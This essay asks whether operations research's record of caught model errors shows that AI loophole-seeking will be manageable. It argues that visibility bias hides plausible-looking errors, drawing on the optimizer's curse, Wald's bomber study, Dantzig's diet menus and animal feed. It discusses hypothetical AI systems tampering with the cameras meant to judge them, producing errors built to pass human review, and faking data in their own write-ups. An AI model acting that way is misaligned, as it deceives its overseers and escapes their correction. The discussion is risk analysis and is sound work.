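# Survivorship and visibility bias in the evidence that exploited model errors are manageable

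## The argument from operations research and the cases it may be missing

Operations research uses mathematical models and optimization to plan activities such as production, transport and medical treatment. An analyst describes a problem in equations, and software searches for the plan that scores best under that description. No description is complete, so part of the best plan's score sometimes comes from a mistake in the equations. Some sceptics about the risks of artificial intelligence find the field's history reassuring. They point out that software has been exploiting such mistakes since the late 1940s, and that people have coped because they notice absurd answers and fix the model.

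That history contains only the cases somebody noticed. If a mistake led to a reasonable-looking plan, people may have carried out the plan without ever discovering the mistake. Survivorship bias is the false impression that comes from seeing only the cases that passed some filter. Here the filter is visibility, since easily noticed cases enter the record more often than others. This kind of selection is called visibility bias.

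### Models, solvers and their errors

A workshop makes tables and benches. Each table brings in 60 dollars of profit and takes three hours of labour, each bench brings in 35 dollars and takes two hours, and the workshop has 120 hours of labour a week. The objective is the quantity to be made as large as possible, here total profit, and the limit on hours is a constraint. The objective, the constraint and the numbers in them make up the model. This model is a linear program because the objective and the constraint are both linear in the quantities to be chosen, with no squares or products of unknowns. A solver is software that finds the best solution to such a model, taking the model as given. Here it returns 40 tables, no benches and a profit of 2,400 dollars, because an hour spent on tables earns 20 dollars and an hour spent on benches earns only 17.50. The plan uses all 120 hours, so the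 labour limit is a binding constraint, meaning one that the optimal solution meets exactly.

Now suppose someone enters 1.5 hours per bench instead of 2. With that figure, benches appear to earn a little over 23 dollars an hour, so the solver switches to 80 benches and predicts earnings of 2,800 dollars. In the real workshop, 120 hours yield 60 benches and 2,100 dollars, which is 300 less than the tables would have earned. If the error had gone the other way, to 2.5 hours, the solver would still have left benches out and the plan would not have changed.

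This asymmetry is why a solver favours solutions whose value the model overstates. Nothing in its procedure separates a profitable plan from one that a typing mistake has made look profitable, and mistakes that flatter a plan push it towards the top of the ranking. An exploited model error is a mistake or omission of this sort: it makes a solution look better than it is and so helps that solution win. (Errors that understate a good plan also cost money, because the solver passes the plan over. They are harder still to see, since the plan that wins then performs as promised.)

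How odd a result looks doesn't depend on how it came about. If the typist had entered 0.02 hours for a bench, the solver's plan would have been for 6,000 benches a week, and no foreman would have ordered the timber. That error is conspicuous because a competent reader would see that its result is absurd. The plan for 80 benches rests on a plausible-looking error, which passes ordinary review because its result doesn't seem odd.

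### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that ordinary uncertainty is enough to make the winning plan disappoint, even if nobody makes a typing error. Suppose a decision maker estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value. On average, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

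Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, so each is as likely to be too low as too high. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is below zero only when all three estimates are, and that happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to overestimate the chosen option by 0.85 standard deviations. With four options the expected overestimate is 1.03 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54.

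A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, covers the general case. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, with the subscript c for the chosen option and b for the option that is truly best. The chosen option won, so V_c is at least V_b. The other option is truly the best, so μ_b is at least μ_c. Hence

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, must average zero or more.

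Two things shrink the effect. If the estimates share a common error, such as one forecast of the oil price that enters every option, the error lifts or lowers all of them together and does little to decide the winner. And if one option is far better than the rest, it tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler worked out the case of three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the numbers wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, replaced them:

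| Gap between options (Δ) | Average overestimate as first printed | Corrected average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse therefore shrinks much more slowly than the original paper suggested. When the gap is two standard deviations, the analyst picks the right option more than nine times in ten but still overestimates it by a fifth of a standard deviation.

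These figures do not measure harm. In the example with three equal options, the decision maker loses nothing, because every option is worth the same; only the expectation was wrong. Gelman, a statistician who published a similar analysis in 2007, makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026): the optimizer need not be choosing badly, but a naive estimate of what the choice will bring is too optimistic. Harm occurs only if the error leads the decision maker to pass over a better plan, as with the benches, or if somebody relies on the inflated estimate.

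The figure of 0.85 does not carry over to a linear program either. A solver chooses among an enormous number of plans, which makes the optimizer's curse worse, but those plans draw on the same data, so their errors are largely correlated, which makes it milder. The direction of the bias does carry over. Smith and Winkler note that other optimization-based processes rank alternatives in the same way, and they propose pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. They also argued in 2006, more than half a century after the first linear programs, that people in decision analysis and management science did not understand or appreciate the effect well. This fits poorly with the idea that practitioners soon learn where their methods mislead them.

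### The argument and its critics

The idea entered the debate on AI as a reply to a forecast. Part I of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society ever better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while people lose the things they care about. In this forecast, companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Christiano expects people to recognise such problems and patch them "for a while". Later the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning, and there may be no single point at which people broadly agree that things have gone wrong.

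Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, replied the same year in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), offering three objections but calling none of them decisive. The historical objection uses the example of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for solving linear programs in the late 1940s and got absurd menus when he tried to plan a diet with it. Grue_Slinky generalizes that people apply a new method as widely as they can, then "quickly notice" where it fails to solve their problem, and that this exploratory phase rarely causes large-scale harm. Grue_Slinky argues that anyone who expects AI to go differently should explain why. Another objection is that a good deal of machine learning was already in use by the end of the 2010s, and Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence of Christiano's scenario unfolding.

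The post is brief and leaves some steps for the reader to supply. Filled in, the argument from operations research runs like this:

1. For decades, solvers have found and used errors in the models that people gave them.
2. In the cases on record, people noticed the bad result and corrected the model before it did serious harm.
3. The cases that never reached the record resemble the ones that did.
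4. AI systems that seek loopholes in their goals resemble solvers in the respects that decide whether people notice and correct the result.

*Conclusion:* loophole-seeking by AI will be manageable, as exploited errors in operations research have been.

The argument is inductive, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. But it needs every premise. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but without it premise 2 only describes a collection of anecdotes.

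The replies to Grue_Slinky challenged premise 4, the similarity between solvers and AI. One commenter held that Christiano's scenario concerns a world in which AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, for which history offers little precedent. Another argued that the early algorithms only gave recommendations, which people could carry out or ignore, so there was almost no risk in finding out what the algorithms could do. Modern systems that learn by acting, in this commenter's view, have to be run in some environment before anyone learns much about their behaviour, and their mistakes are subtler. The commenter thought it would have taken more carelessness to cause a catastrophe with linear optimization. As evidence, the commenter cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that social media algorithms, in maximizing clicks, had already changed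 their users to make them more predictable, but added that, according to another expert, Facebook had since changed its system.

According to this reply, the record of operations research is indeed as benign as Grue_Slinky supposed, but AI will not repeat it. Yet the freedom to reject a recommendation protects people only when they have a reason to reject it. A foreman throws away a plan for 6,000 benches, but if the plan is for a plausible 80, he orders the timber, and it no longer matters that the solver only recommended it.

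In the discussion under his own post, Christiano imagined an AI trained to bring about scenes that people approve of when they watch them on video. He expected that by the time things had gone badly wrong, the videos would "still look fine". Carl Shulman asked whether such an AI might tamper with the camera instead. Christiano thought people would most likely avoid such overt failures for a long time, because most plausible ways for an AI to corrupt a sensor pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. Shulman answered that such in-between scenarios seemed unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, would promptly use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as click-maximization, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly all control. If Christiano is right about the videos, AI differs from solvers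 in how easily people can spot its errors. The objective of a diet or production model contains no term for looking sensible, so its errors often look ridiculous. But a system that trainers reward for results that pass human review is under pressure to produce errors that look plausible. Both Christiano's and Shulman's claims are forecasts made in a forum thread without data, and they don't establish what happened in operations research itself.

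### Wald's missing aircraft

The best-known study of survivorship bias comes from operations research. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked out how likely a hit was to bring down an aircraft. This was difficult because investigators could count bullet holes only on the planes that came back.

Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a set of memoranda written around 1943, demonstrates the method on invented data. Of 400 bombers, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald's first step is to find q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit, on the assumptions that earlier hits do not weaken it and that only hits bring planes down. If 17% of all the planes came back with one hit, then 17%/q must have received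 exactly one. If 7.2% came back with two, then 7.2%/q² must have received two, and so on. These shares have to add up to the 40% of planes that did not return unscathed:

0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.40

The solution is q = 0.85, so a hit downs a plane 15% of the time.

The second step uses the location of the hits. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface but have 19% of the holes on the returning planes. The fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and has 39% of the holes. If enemy fire falls evenly over the surface, the engine hits missing from the count are on planes that did not return. To get the chance of surviving a hit on a given part, Wald multiplies q by the part's share of the observed holes and divides by its share of the surface. The result is 0.61 for the engines and 0.95 for the fuselage. A hit on an engine therefore downs the plane 39% of the time and a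 hit on the fuselage 5% of the time, even though the returning planes have 39 holes in the engines and 78 in the fuselage.

The second step depends on knowing how the fire was spread over the plane, and Wald showed that this cannot be learned from the returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. It may be that nothing ever hits the second area, or that every hit there is fatal. The data fit both explanations, so an investigator needs other information to choose between them. Wald suggested using knowledge of how the guns scatter their fire, or running a trial with dummy bullets.

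The record of operations research poses the same problem. If nearly all the exploited errors on record are conspicuous, that could be because plausible-looking errors are rare, in which case the argument from operations research stands, or because they are common but seldom discovered. The record alone can't settle which. It would help to have cases in which someone checked plans that looked fine, as the counterpart of the dummy bullets.

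Wald at least knew how many planes were missing, because the air force had counted those that set out and those that failed to return. No one has a comparable count of the models that analysts have solved and acted on. Flawed plans are also harder to notice than lost bombers, because a plan with an undetected flaw stays in service and looks like a success.

Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour, so the popular story that he told the generals to put armour where the holes were not goes beyond the documents. Casselman did find support for the core of the story in a later note by W. Allen Wallis, a source for much of what historians know of the group. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald reasoned otherwise.

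### How an error enters the record

Before an exploited error can become part of the published history of operations research, someone has to notice that a result is wrong, someone has to trace the fault to the model, someone has to write the finding down, and someone has to publish it. The chance that all this happens is a product:

P(recorded) = P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(written down, if traced) × P(published, if written down)

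The first two factors together make up the detection probability, the chance that an error of a given kind is noticed and traced to its cause. Even with a 50% chance of passing each of the four stages, only one error in sixteen would reach the record. But the argument depends less on how small this overall probability is than on how much it differs between conspicuous and plausible-looking errors. If both kinds reached the record equally often, the record would be sparse but representative of the two kinds.

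The two plans are unlikely to get through equally often. People notice a plan for 6,000 benches before anyone cuts a plank. The plan for 80 can be caught only through its results, which are a poor guide. Smith and Winkler observe that the decision maker typically never learns the true value of a recommended option, because they see only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. They also don't see what the rejected plans would have produced.

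Tracing a shortfall to an error in the model is harder still. When the workshop finishes 60 benches instead of 80, the manager notices, but may well conclude that the carpenters are slow. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* imagines an episode with the same structure, in which AI systems write up new algorithms with faked data and people build the algorithms into their own systems. They use them for some time before unexpected behaviour leads them to investigate, and they find that the algorithms brought no improvement. It would be more worrying if the behaviour were never unexpected enough to make anyone investigate.

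Whether an error is written down and published depends more on people's motives than on the error itself. An analyst who finds the wrong figure for bench labour corrects it and runs the solver again. Few would write a memorandum about that, but colleagues will repeat a story about 6,000 benches for years. Useful work can also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to the publisher's summary of Wald's memoranda, analysts applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, yet the work had never appeared outside official circles before 1980. According to Casselman, Wallis found a box of the group's papers when moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who judged most of the contents not worth preserving and saved only the package by Wald.

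The faulty table in the paper on the optimizer's curse passed all four stages. No solver had exploited the error, but it looked plausible because the overestimates shrank smoothly as the gap between options grew, as theory predicts. The table appeared in a leading journal. A reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler found the fault in their simulation, wrote it up and thanked him. But this calculation was published, any reader could repeat its set-up, and Smith and Winkler were willing to correct it. A company's production plan has few outside readers, and nobody is obliged to give them a correction.

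The selection effect therefore bears on premise 3, the assumption that unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones. It does not prove the premise false, just as holes in one half of a returning plane do not prove that hits to the other half are fatal. The effect does not call the recorded cases into question, and it is independent of the commenters' doubts about whether solvers resemble AI.

Defenders of the argument can also fairly reply that detection depends on how much damage an error does, as well as on how the plan looked. Investigators would examine an error that wrecked a company or killed many people, however sensible the plan had seemed. On this view, the unrecorded cases are mostly small, and defenders can replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that the missing cases are no worse than the known ones. This reply is strongest for sudden, concentrated harm. It is weaker when the loss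 is spread over many weeks or many people, each of whom can explain it some other way.

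## Diet planning: absurd menus for Dantzig and shortfalls in animal feed

The diet problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs. It was an early test for linear programming, and Grue_Slinky's example of absurd menus comes from a variation on it. Manufacturers use the same kind of model to choose feed recipes for chickens, pigs and cattle. Besides judging whether a recipe looks sensible, people can have a laboratory measure what a batch of the feed contains.

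### Dantzig's menus

In the early 1950s George Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. He told the story in his essay *The Diet Problem* (1990), which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length.

Dantzig needed an objective other than saving money. He reasoned that the trouble with dieting is always being hungry, so he set out to maximize the feeling of being full. He measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. He limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day, fed data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer, and told his wife Anne to cook whatever menu it produced, starting that evening. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy and objected that they solved models to make schedules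 for other people to follow.

Anne called to ask what to cook, and Dantzig read her the amounts. She found the diet "a bit weird but conceivable" and asked whether that was all. It also called for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food after finding that his data source listed it as a very weak acid with zero water content, so the model counted its full weight as filling food.

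The next day's menu again seemed plausible, except for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four of them into a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit out the brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The third menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would even make it to the hospital after eating that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. The fourth menu was almost the same but replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, apparently because the two have similar nutritional contents. Anne then took the good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own,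 on which he lost 22 pounds.

The story fits the argument from operations research well, since Dantzig and his wife, Anne, noticed every absurdity within a day and the worst harm was a mouthful of salt water. But they noticed only the absurdities. The rest of the first menu, which the story doesn't record, came from the same data and the same rough measure of fullness as the vinegar. If the table had understated the water in some other food by a third, the solver might have prescribed a large but not ridiculous portion of it. In Dantzig's account, nobody looked for such an error. Anne was judging whether a person could eat the meal, not whether the figures behind it were right.

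The model already lacked a salt limit when Anne called the first menu conceivable. The omission came to light a day later, and only because the number of bouillon cubes was absurd. If the menu had called for six cubes spread over the day, Dantzig might well have drunk the broth and never called his doctor. He capped bouillon cubes, but by his account the model still had no limit on salt from other foods. Similarly, the cap on bran didn't change whatever had made bran attractive, and molasses replaced it. Each repair addressed only the symptom someone had noticed, which is one reason a series of such repairs can leave less visible errors behind.

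As Fulkerson's objection brings out, Dantzig also had the advantage of having built the model whose diet he planned to eat. When he tasted the brine, he could change the equations himself, whereas most people who live with an optimized plan have never seen the model.

### Stigler's diet with newer data

Dantzig's first large test of the simplex algorithm, in 1947, used data the economist George Stigler had published two years earlier. Stigler wanted the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, chosen from 77 foods with known retail prices. No direct method existed, so he worked by elimination and trial. Nine clerks with desk calculators later spent about 120 working days finding the optimum, which cost $39.69 a year, within 24 cents of Stigler's answer.

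Stigler knew his model left things out. He wrote that the body needs about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, that some nutrients were probably still undiscovered, and that it would be a long time before anyone knew these needs precisely. He also stressed that nobody recommended such a diet. The low-cost diets that dietitians drew up cost two or three times as much, because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods.

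In *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited*, Garille and Gass (2001) solved the problem again with Stigler's 77 foods but updated prices, nutrient contents and recommended allowances. According to *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the cheapest diet at 1998 prices cost $651.27 a year for a man aged 25 to 50 and $535.27 for a woman of the same age. The man's daily menu consisted of wheat flour, rolled oats, milk, peanut butter, seven tablespoons of lard, cabbage, pork and beans, nearly two bananas, and small amounts of liver, orange, carrot and potato. Apart from the large amount of lard, this is the food of a frugal household, and it covers all six food groups of the US Department of Agriculture.

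Yet neither diet supplied enough copper or polyunsaturated fat. The man's diet was also short of carbohydrate, and manganese exceeded its upper limit. An optimal solution satisfies every constraint in its model, so the solver cannot have been enforcing these four limits. Someone reading the menu might object to the lard but would not suspect a lack of copper. The problem became visible when somebody compared the finished diets with a longer list of nutrients than the model included.

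Dantzig and his wife didn't make this check. The stakes were low, since nobody was going to live on these diets for years. Two diets from one model show that a solver can return a sensible-looking menu that breaks several nutritional limits at once, but not how often this happens. INFORMS remarks that the diet problem does not work well for diets that people are meant to follow literally, but has proved very valuable for mixing chicken and cattle feed.

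### Why half the batches of feed fall short

Feed manufacturers took up linear programming early. IBM's old manual for the trade, *Linear Programming-Feed Manufacturing*, dates the technique's commercial importance to the early 1950s. It estimates that linear programming saves at least two dollars per ton of feed and warns that companies without it often can't compete on cost. The practice has lasted, and *Commercial poultry feed formulation* (Alhotan, 2021) describes modern commercial recipes as generally based on least cost and produced by linear programming.

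A two-ingredient example shows what the solver does. IBM's price list has maize meal, with 8.6% protein, at $54 a ton and soybean meal, with 51% protein, at $84. Suppose a chicken feed made from these must contain at least 22% protein, the minimum in IBM's sample recipe. Maize alone would be cheapest but has far too little protein. Replacing maize with soybean meal adds about 71 cents to the cost of a ton for each percentage point of protein gained. The cheapest acceptable mix therefore has exactly 22% protein. It is 68.4% maize and 31.6% soybean meal and costs $63.48 a ton.

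Protein is a binding constraint because it is costly. A nutrient that the cheap ingredients supply in abundance ends up above its minimum, but the solver leaves no surplus of anything that costs extra. Usually several constraints bind at once. In a linear program's solution, the number of ingredients used normally equals the number of binding constraints, not counting ingredients held at their own limits. The two-ingredient feed has two binding constraints, the protein minimum and the rule that the shares add up to 100%. An eight-ingredient recipe would normally have about seven requirements exactly at their limits, in addition to the 100% rule.

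The model uses a fixed protein content of 51% for soybean meal, but 51% is only an average. One delivery may contain 49% and another 53%. A 49% delivery produces feed with 21.4% protein, below the 22% minimum. If the ingredients vary symmetrically around their averages, the feed varies symmetrically around 22%, and half of all batches fall short.

Feed Strategy, a trade magazine, gives every nutrient in a least-cost recipe a 50% chance of being below target. That is true only of binding nutrients, which the recipe supplies at exactly the required minimum, since a nutrient in ample surplus will rarely fall short. But the binding nutrients are the expensive ones, and their shortfalls are hard to see. A recipe of two-thirds maize and one-third soybean meal looks ordinary, and so does a batch of feed with 21.4% protein. The model leaves out variation in the ingredients' nutrient content, which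 makes the cheapest mix look adequate.

A feed maker can reduce the risk of a shortfall by aiming above the minimum. The protection a margin gives depends on how much the nutrient varies from batch to batch, so the margin can be measured in standard deviations of the nutrient's level in the finished feed. If that level is normally distributed, 69% of batches will meet the minimum with a margin of half a standard deviation, and 90% will with a margin of 1.28. Each additional binding nutrient makes a shortfall more likely. If three vary independently and have the same margin in standard deviations, the chance of meeting all three minimums is the cube of the chance for one.

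| Margin (standard deviations) | Batches that meet one minimum | Batches that meet three independent minimums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 33% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 73% |
| 1.645 | 95% | 86% |

Without a margin, seven batches in eight fall short on at least one of the three nutrients if the nutrients vary independently. Real nutrients do not, because a delivery of soybean meal that is rich in protein tends to be rich in amino acids too. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of nutrients, a quarter of the batches would meet all three minimums instead of an eighth, and with perfect correlation half would.

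These percentages count shortfalls of any size, and many will be slight. An animal also eats from many batches over its life, and the good ones partly make up for the bad. This averaging makes the shortfalls smaller, but if the feed is aimed exactly at the minimum, an animal's average intake is still as likely to be below the minimum as above it.

The 50% figure also depends on the averages in the table being correct. Because of the optimizer's curse, the solver tends to pick ingredients whose protein the table overstates, just as Dantzig's program picked the one food with an impossible water content. More than half the batches would then fall short.

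### Margins, their price and what they protect against

Researchers dealt with the problem early. Van de Panne and Popp (1963), in *Minimum-Cost Cattle Feed Under Probabilistic Protein Constraints*, took the composition of the ingredients to be random and replaced the protein minimum with a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with a chosen probability. For normally distributed protein this means

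average protein − z × standard deviation of the mix ≥ minimum,

where z is 1.28 for a probability of 90% and 1.645 for 95%. If the ingredients vary independently, the variance of the mix is the sum of each ingredient's variance times the square of its share. The standard deviation is the square root of that sum, so the constraint is no longer linear and the simplex algorithm can't handle it. Van de Panne and Popp solved an example with a nonlinear method. (Robust optimization, which protects a plan against a whole range of possible data errors, is a later relative of this approach.)

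The software company GAMS includes a small model of this type, the *Chance Constraint Feed Mix Problem*, in its model library. It mixes barley, oats, sesame and groundnut meal into a cattle feed with at least 21% protein and 5% fat. With average figures, the cheapest feed is 68.5% barley, 1.3% oats and 30.2% sesame, at 28.94 guilders a ton. Sesame is a cheap source of protein and fat, but its protein content has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, against about half a point for barley. The linear model uses only averages, so this variability doesn't count against sesame. The feed averages exactly 21% protein with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and sesame accounts for 93% of the variance. So half the batches are below the minimum, and about one in six has less than 19.6% protein.

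With a chance constraint at 95%, the best mix becomes 63.6% barley, 31.3% sesame and 5.2% groundnut meal. Average protein rises to 23.4%, and the price rises by 3.3%. A buyer comparing the two recipes could not tell by looking that this one fails one time in twenty and the other fails half the time.

Feed makers can also keep using a linear program, either by raising the requirement or by entering each ingredient's nutrient content as slightly below its average. The second method is easy but wasteful. In the first cattle feed above, the ingredients' standard deviations, weighted by their shares, add up to 1.74 points. The standard deviation of the mix is only 1.41, because a low-protein delivery of one ingredient often coincides with a high-protein delivery of another. A margin based on the sum therefore adds more protein than the chosen probability requires.

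Tozer (2000), in *Least-cost ration formulations for Holstein dairy heifers*, compared the cost of all three methods when the aim was an 80% chance that a heifer's protein intake would reach the national minimum. For animals gaining 800 grams a day, the ration from a stochastic program, which builds the variation into the model as a chance constraint does, cost 3.5% more than the ration from the plain linear program. Raising the requirement cost 5.5% more, and adding a safety margin cost 7.6% more. Alhotan, Pesti and Colson (2014), in *Reducing crude protein variability and maximizing savings when formulating corn-soybean meal-based feeds*, calculated that a safety margin added $3.40 to the cost of a ton of chicken feed. They also found that a mill can cut the variation in protein by at least half if it stores above-average and below-average deliveries in separate bins and adjusts its recipes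 accordingly. Colson and Pesti (2014), in *Estimating Crude Protein Variability and Savings of Broiler Feeds Using Microsoft Excel*, mention a 20% cost increase for raising the share of batches that meet the protein requirement from 50% to 80%. That is far above Tozer's figures for the same probability, so it should perhaps be read as an illustration.

How much harm the shortfall does when nobody adds a margin is much less clear. Alhotan and colleagues say that too little protein slows growth and that too much wastes money and causes pollution, but they calculated the price of feed, not the weight of birds. The nearest thing to a direct test is *Laying hen production responses to least cost rations formulated with stochastic programming* (Cravener, Roush and D'Alfonso, 1994), which reports an experiment on 480 hens. The hens ate one of four feeds for twelve periods of 28 days. All four feeds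 had at least a 69% chance of containing enough of two amino acids, methionine and lysine. For calcium and phosphorus, the probability was 69% in two feeds and 90% in the other two. At each level, the researchers made one feed by stochastic programming and the other with a linear program and a safety margin.

The stochastic feeds were cheaper, at $155.00 a ton against $155.70 for the lower probability and $156.30 against $157.71 for the higher one. Cravener and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four feeds in egg production, feed per dozen eggs, mortality, egg weight or the proportion of shell. This mildly supports the argument from operations research, because it suggests that an extra 21 percentage points of protection against a shortage of calcium or phosphorus made little practical difference. But every feed in the trial had a margin, so the trial did not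 compare a feed with a margin to one aimed exactly at the minimum, which is the comparison that matters most here.

On real farms, the solver's recipe is only the first of several versions of the ration. Rossow and Aly (2013), in *Variation in nutrients formulated and nutrients supplied on 5 California dairies*, distinguish the ration as calculated by the nutritionist, entered in the farm's software, loaded into the wagon, delivered to the cows and eaten. Rain changes the weight of the feed, scales drift out of adjustment and cows pick out what they like. The researchers collected 272 samples in tubs placed in the feed bunks just before the wagon came past, and sent them to a laboratory. The samples averaged 17.8% protein and 373 milligrams of iron per kilogram, compared with 16.8% and 248 in the recipes. Across farms and pens, the standard deviation was 10% of the average for protein, 22%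 for fat and 42% for sodium.

All five dairies were feeding more protein than national guidelines required, so a cow there was less likely to go short than the 50% figure suggests. Rossow and Aly estimated that lignin, an indigestible fibre, accounted for 5% of the variation in milk yield, fat for 1.4% and protein for 0.3%, while 93% remained unexplained. The surplus of protein may be why protein accounted for so little. Even so, a farmer who judged the feed by the milk, instead of having it analysed as Rossow and Aly did, would have had almost no chance of noticing a moderate error in the recipe.

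Defenders of the argument from operations research can fairly claim animal feed as a success, because the industry found the error even though it looked plausible, and adopted cheap protection. IBM's manual assumes constant ingredients in its sample model, but it tells readers to weigh the cost of testing ingredients against the cost of a safety margin. According to Feed Strategy, most mills still use fixed values for their ingredients, reviewed perhaps once a year, and add margins, so feed sold as 18% protein usually contains between 18% and 19%. More exact methods have spread slowly, and Alhotan's review still lists nutrient variability among the industry's challenges, but a mill can use a simple margin to avoid falling short of the stated nutrient level half the time.

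This success counts against any claim that plausible-looking errors always escape detection, but the circumstances were unusual. Feed makers already knew that ingredients vary, so nobody had to infer the problem from a strange recipe. The IBM manual points out that they would have had to deal with this variation however they chose their recipes. The law requires them to meet the nutrient levels on their labels, and some customers send the feed to a laboratory. Few users of optimization have a product that outsiders routinely test against its label.

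### Dead chicks and a missing vitamin

A safety margin protects only the nutrients that appear in the model. The sample recipe in IBM's manual has constraints on energy, protein, minerals and several amino acids, but none on individual vitamins, which come from a fixed amount of a ready-made supplement. According to the manual, some manufacturers also required minimum amounts of fish meal, whey or alfalfa meal in every recipe because they believed that these ingredients contained unidentified growth factors. Without such minimums, a cost-minimizing solver could drop an expensive ingredient because its benefits are missing from the model.

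In the 1970s researchers were trying to explain why young chickens died of fatty liver and kidney syndrome. The harm was obvious, with sudden deaths and pale livers and kidneys on examination (The Poultry Site, *Biotin Deficiency, Including Fatty Liver and Kidney Syndrome*, 2019), but the cause was much harder to find. Pearson, Johnson and colleagues (1976), in *Fatty Liver and Kidney Syndrome in Chicks*, linked the disorder to commercial diets that were "subsequently found to be low in biotin", a B vitamin. It appeared only when chicks on these diets were also under stress, and mainly in those from young parent flocks. A farmer could therefore have given the same feed to a calm flock with older parents and seen no sign of the syndrome.

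Even the role of biotin was disputed for a time. Two groups had reported in 1973 and 1974 that biotin supplements prevented the syndrome, but Balnave (1975), in *The development of a biotin deficiency in domestic fowl given wheat-based diets*, was not convinced that a simple deficiency explained it. Balnave fed chicks a diet of wheat and meat-and-bone meal, close to one known to produce the syndrome in broilers, with a supplement of ten vitamins and related compounds that left out biotin. The chicks developed cracked skin on their feet within three or four weeks, and in one experiment biotin injections prevented this. But the chicks did not develop fatty livers, and by seven weeks Balnave found no significant biochemical difference between birds with and without extra biotin. Balnave suggested that a shortage of linoleic acid, a fatty acid, might be contributing, since such diets supplied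 only about 70% of the amount a chick was estimated to need.

A biotin constraint in the model might not have helped. According to Feed Strategy, wheat contains more biotin than maize, but birds can absorb little of it. A table of total biotin content would therefore show wheat as the better source, and a recipe could satisfy the constraint but still leave the chicks short of biotin. Like the vinegar entry in Dantzig's data, the table would overstate what a food provides, but a wheat-based chicken feed doesn't look absurd.

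Sensible attempts at a cure could also do harm. *Interrelationships between biotin, choline and other B-vitamins* (1982) reports that adding choline, another nutrient, to a diet short of biotin lowered the chicks' biotin status and increased deaths from the syndrome. Adding a mixture of other B vitamins also raised mortality, and the most chicks died when they received both. A feed maker who responded to the deaths with a richer vitamin supplement that lacked biotin would have killed more birds.

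No source seems to link these diets to least-cost formulation. The technique was common by then, so some of the recipes may have come from a solver, but someone could equally well have chosen wheat and meat-and-bone meal by hand. The case therefore shows what can happen when a diet lacks a nutrient that its designers weren't tracking, but it can't count as an exploited model error.

The biotin case also gives some support to the reply that serious damage attracts investigators however sensible the plan looked. Chicks died, researchers looked for the reason, and The Poultry Site now describes biotin deficiency as rare in birds on properly formulated feed. But the deaths that prompted the search depended on stress and the age of the parent flock as well as on the feed. If the same shortage had slowed the chicks' growth by only a few per cent, farmers would have had many likelier explanations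 to consider before anyone measured the biotin.

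## Ninety linear programs retested with slightly altered data

A feed maker can have a batch tested in a laboratory, but most optimized plans are never tested that way. Anyone with the model can run a rough substitute by keeping the plan fixed, altering the data slightly and checking whether the plan still satisfies the constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, did this with 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of problems for testing solvers. They worked through the library's list instead of picking solutions that somebody had complained about, which makes the study similar to Wald's proposed trial with dummy bullets.

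### Which numbers to doubt

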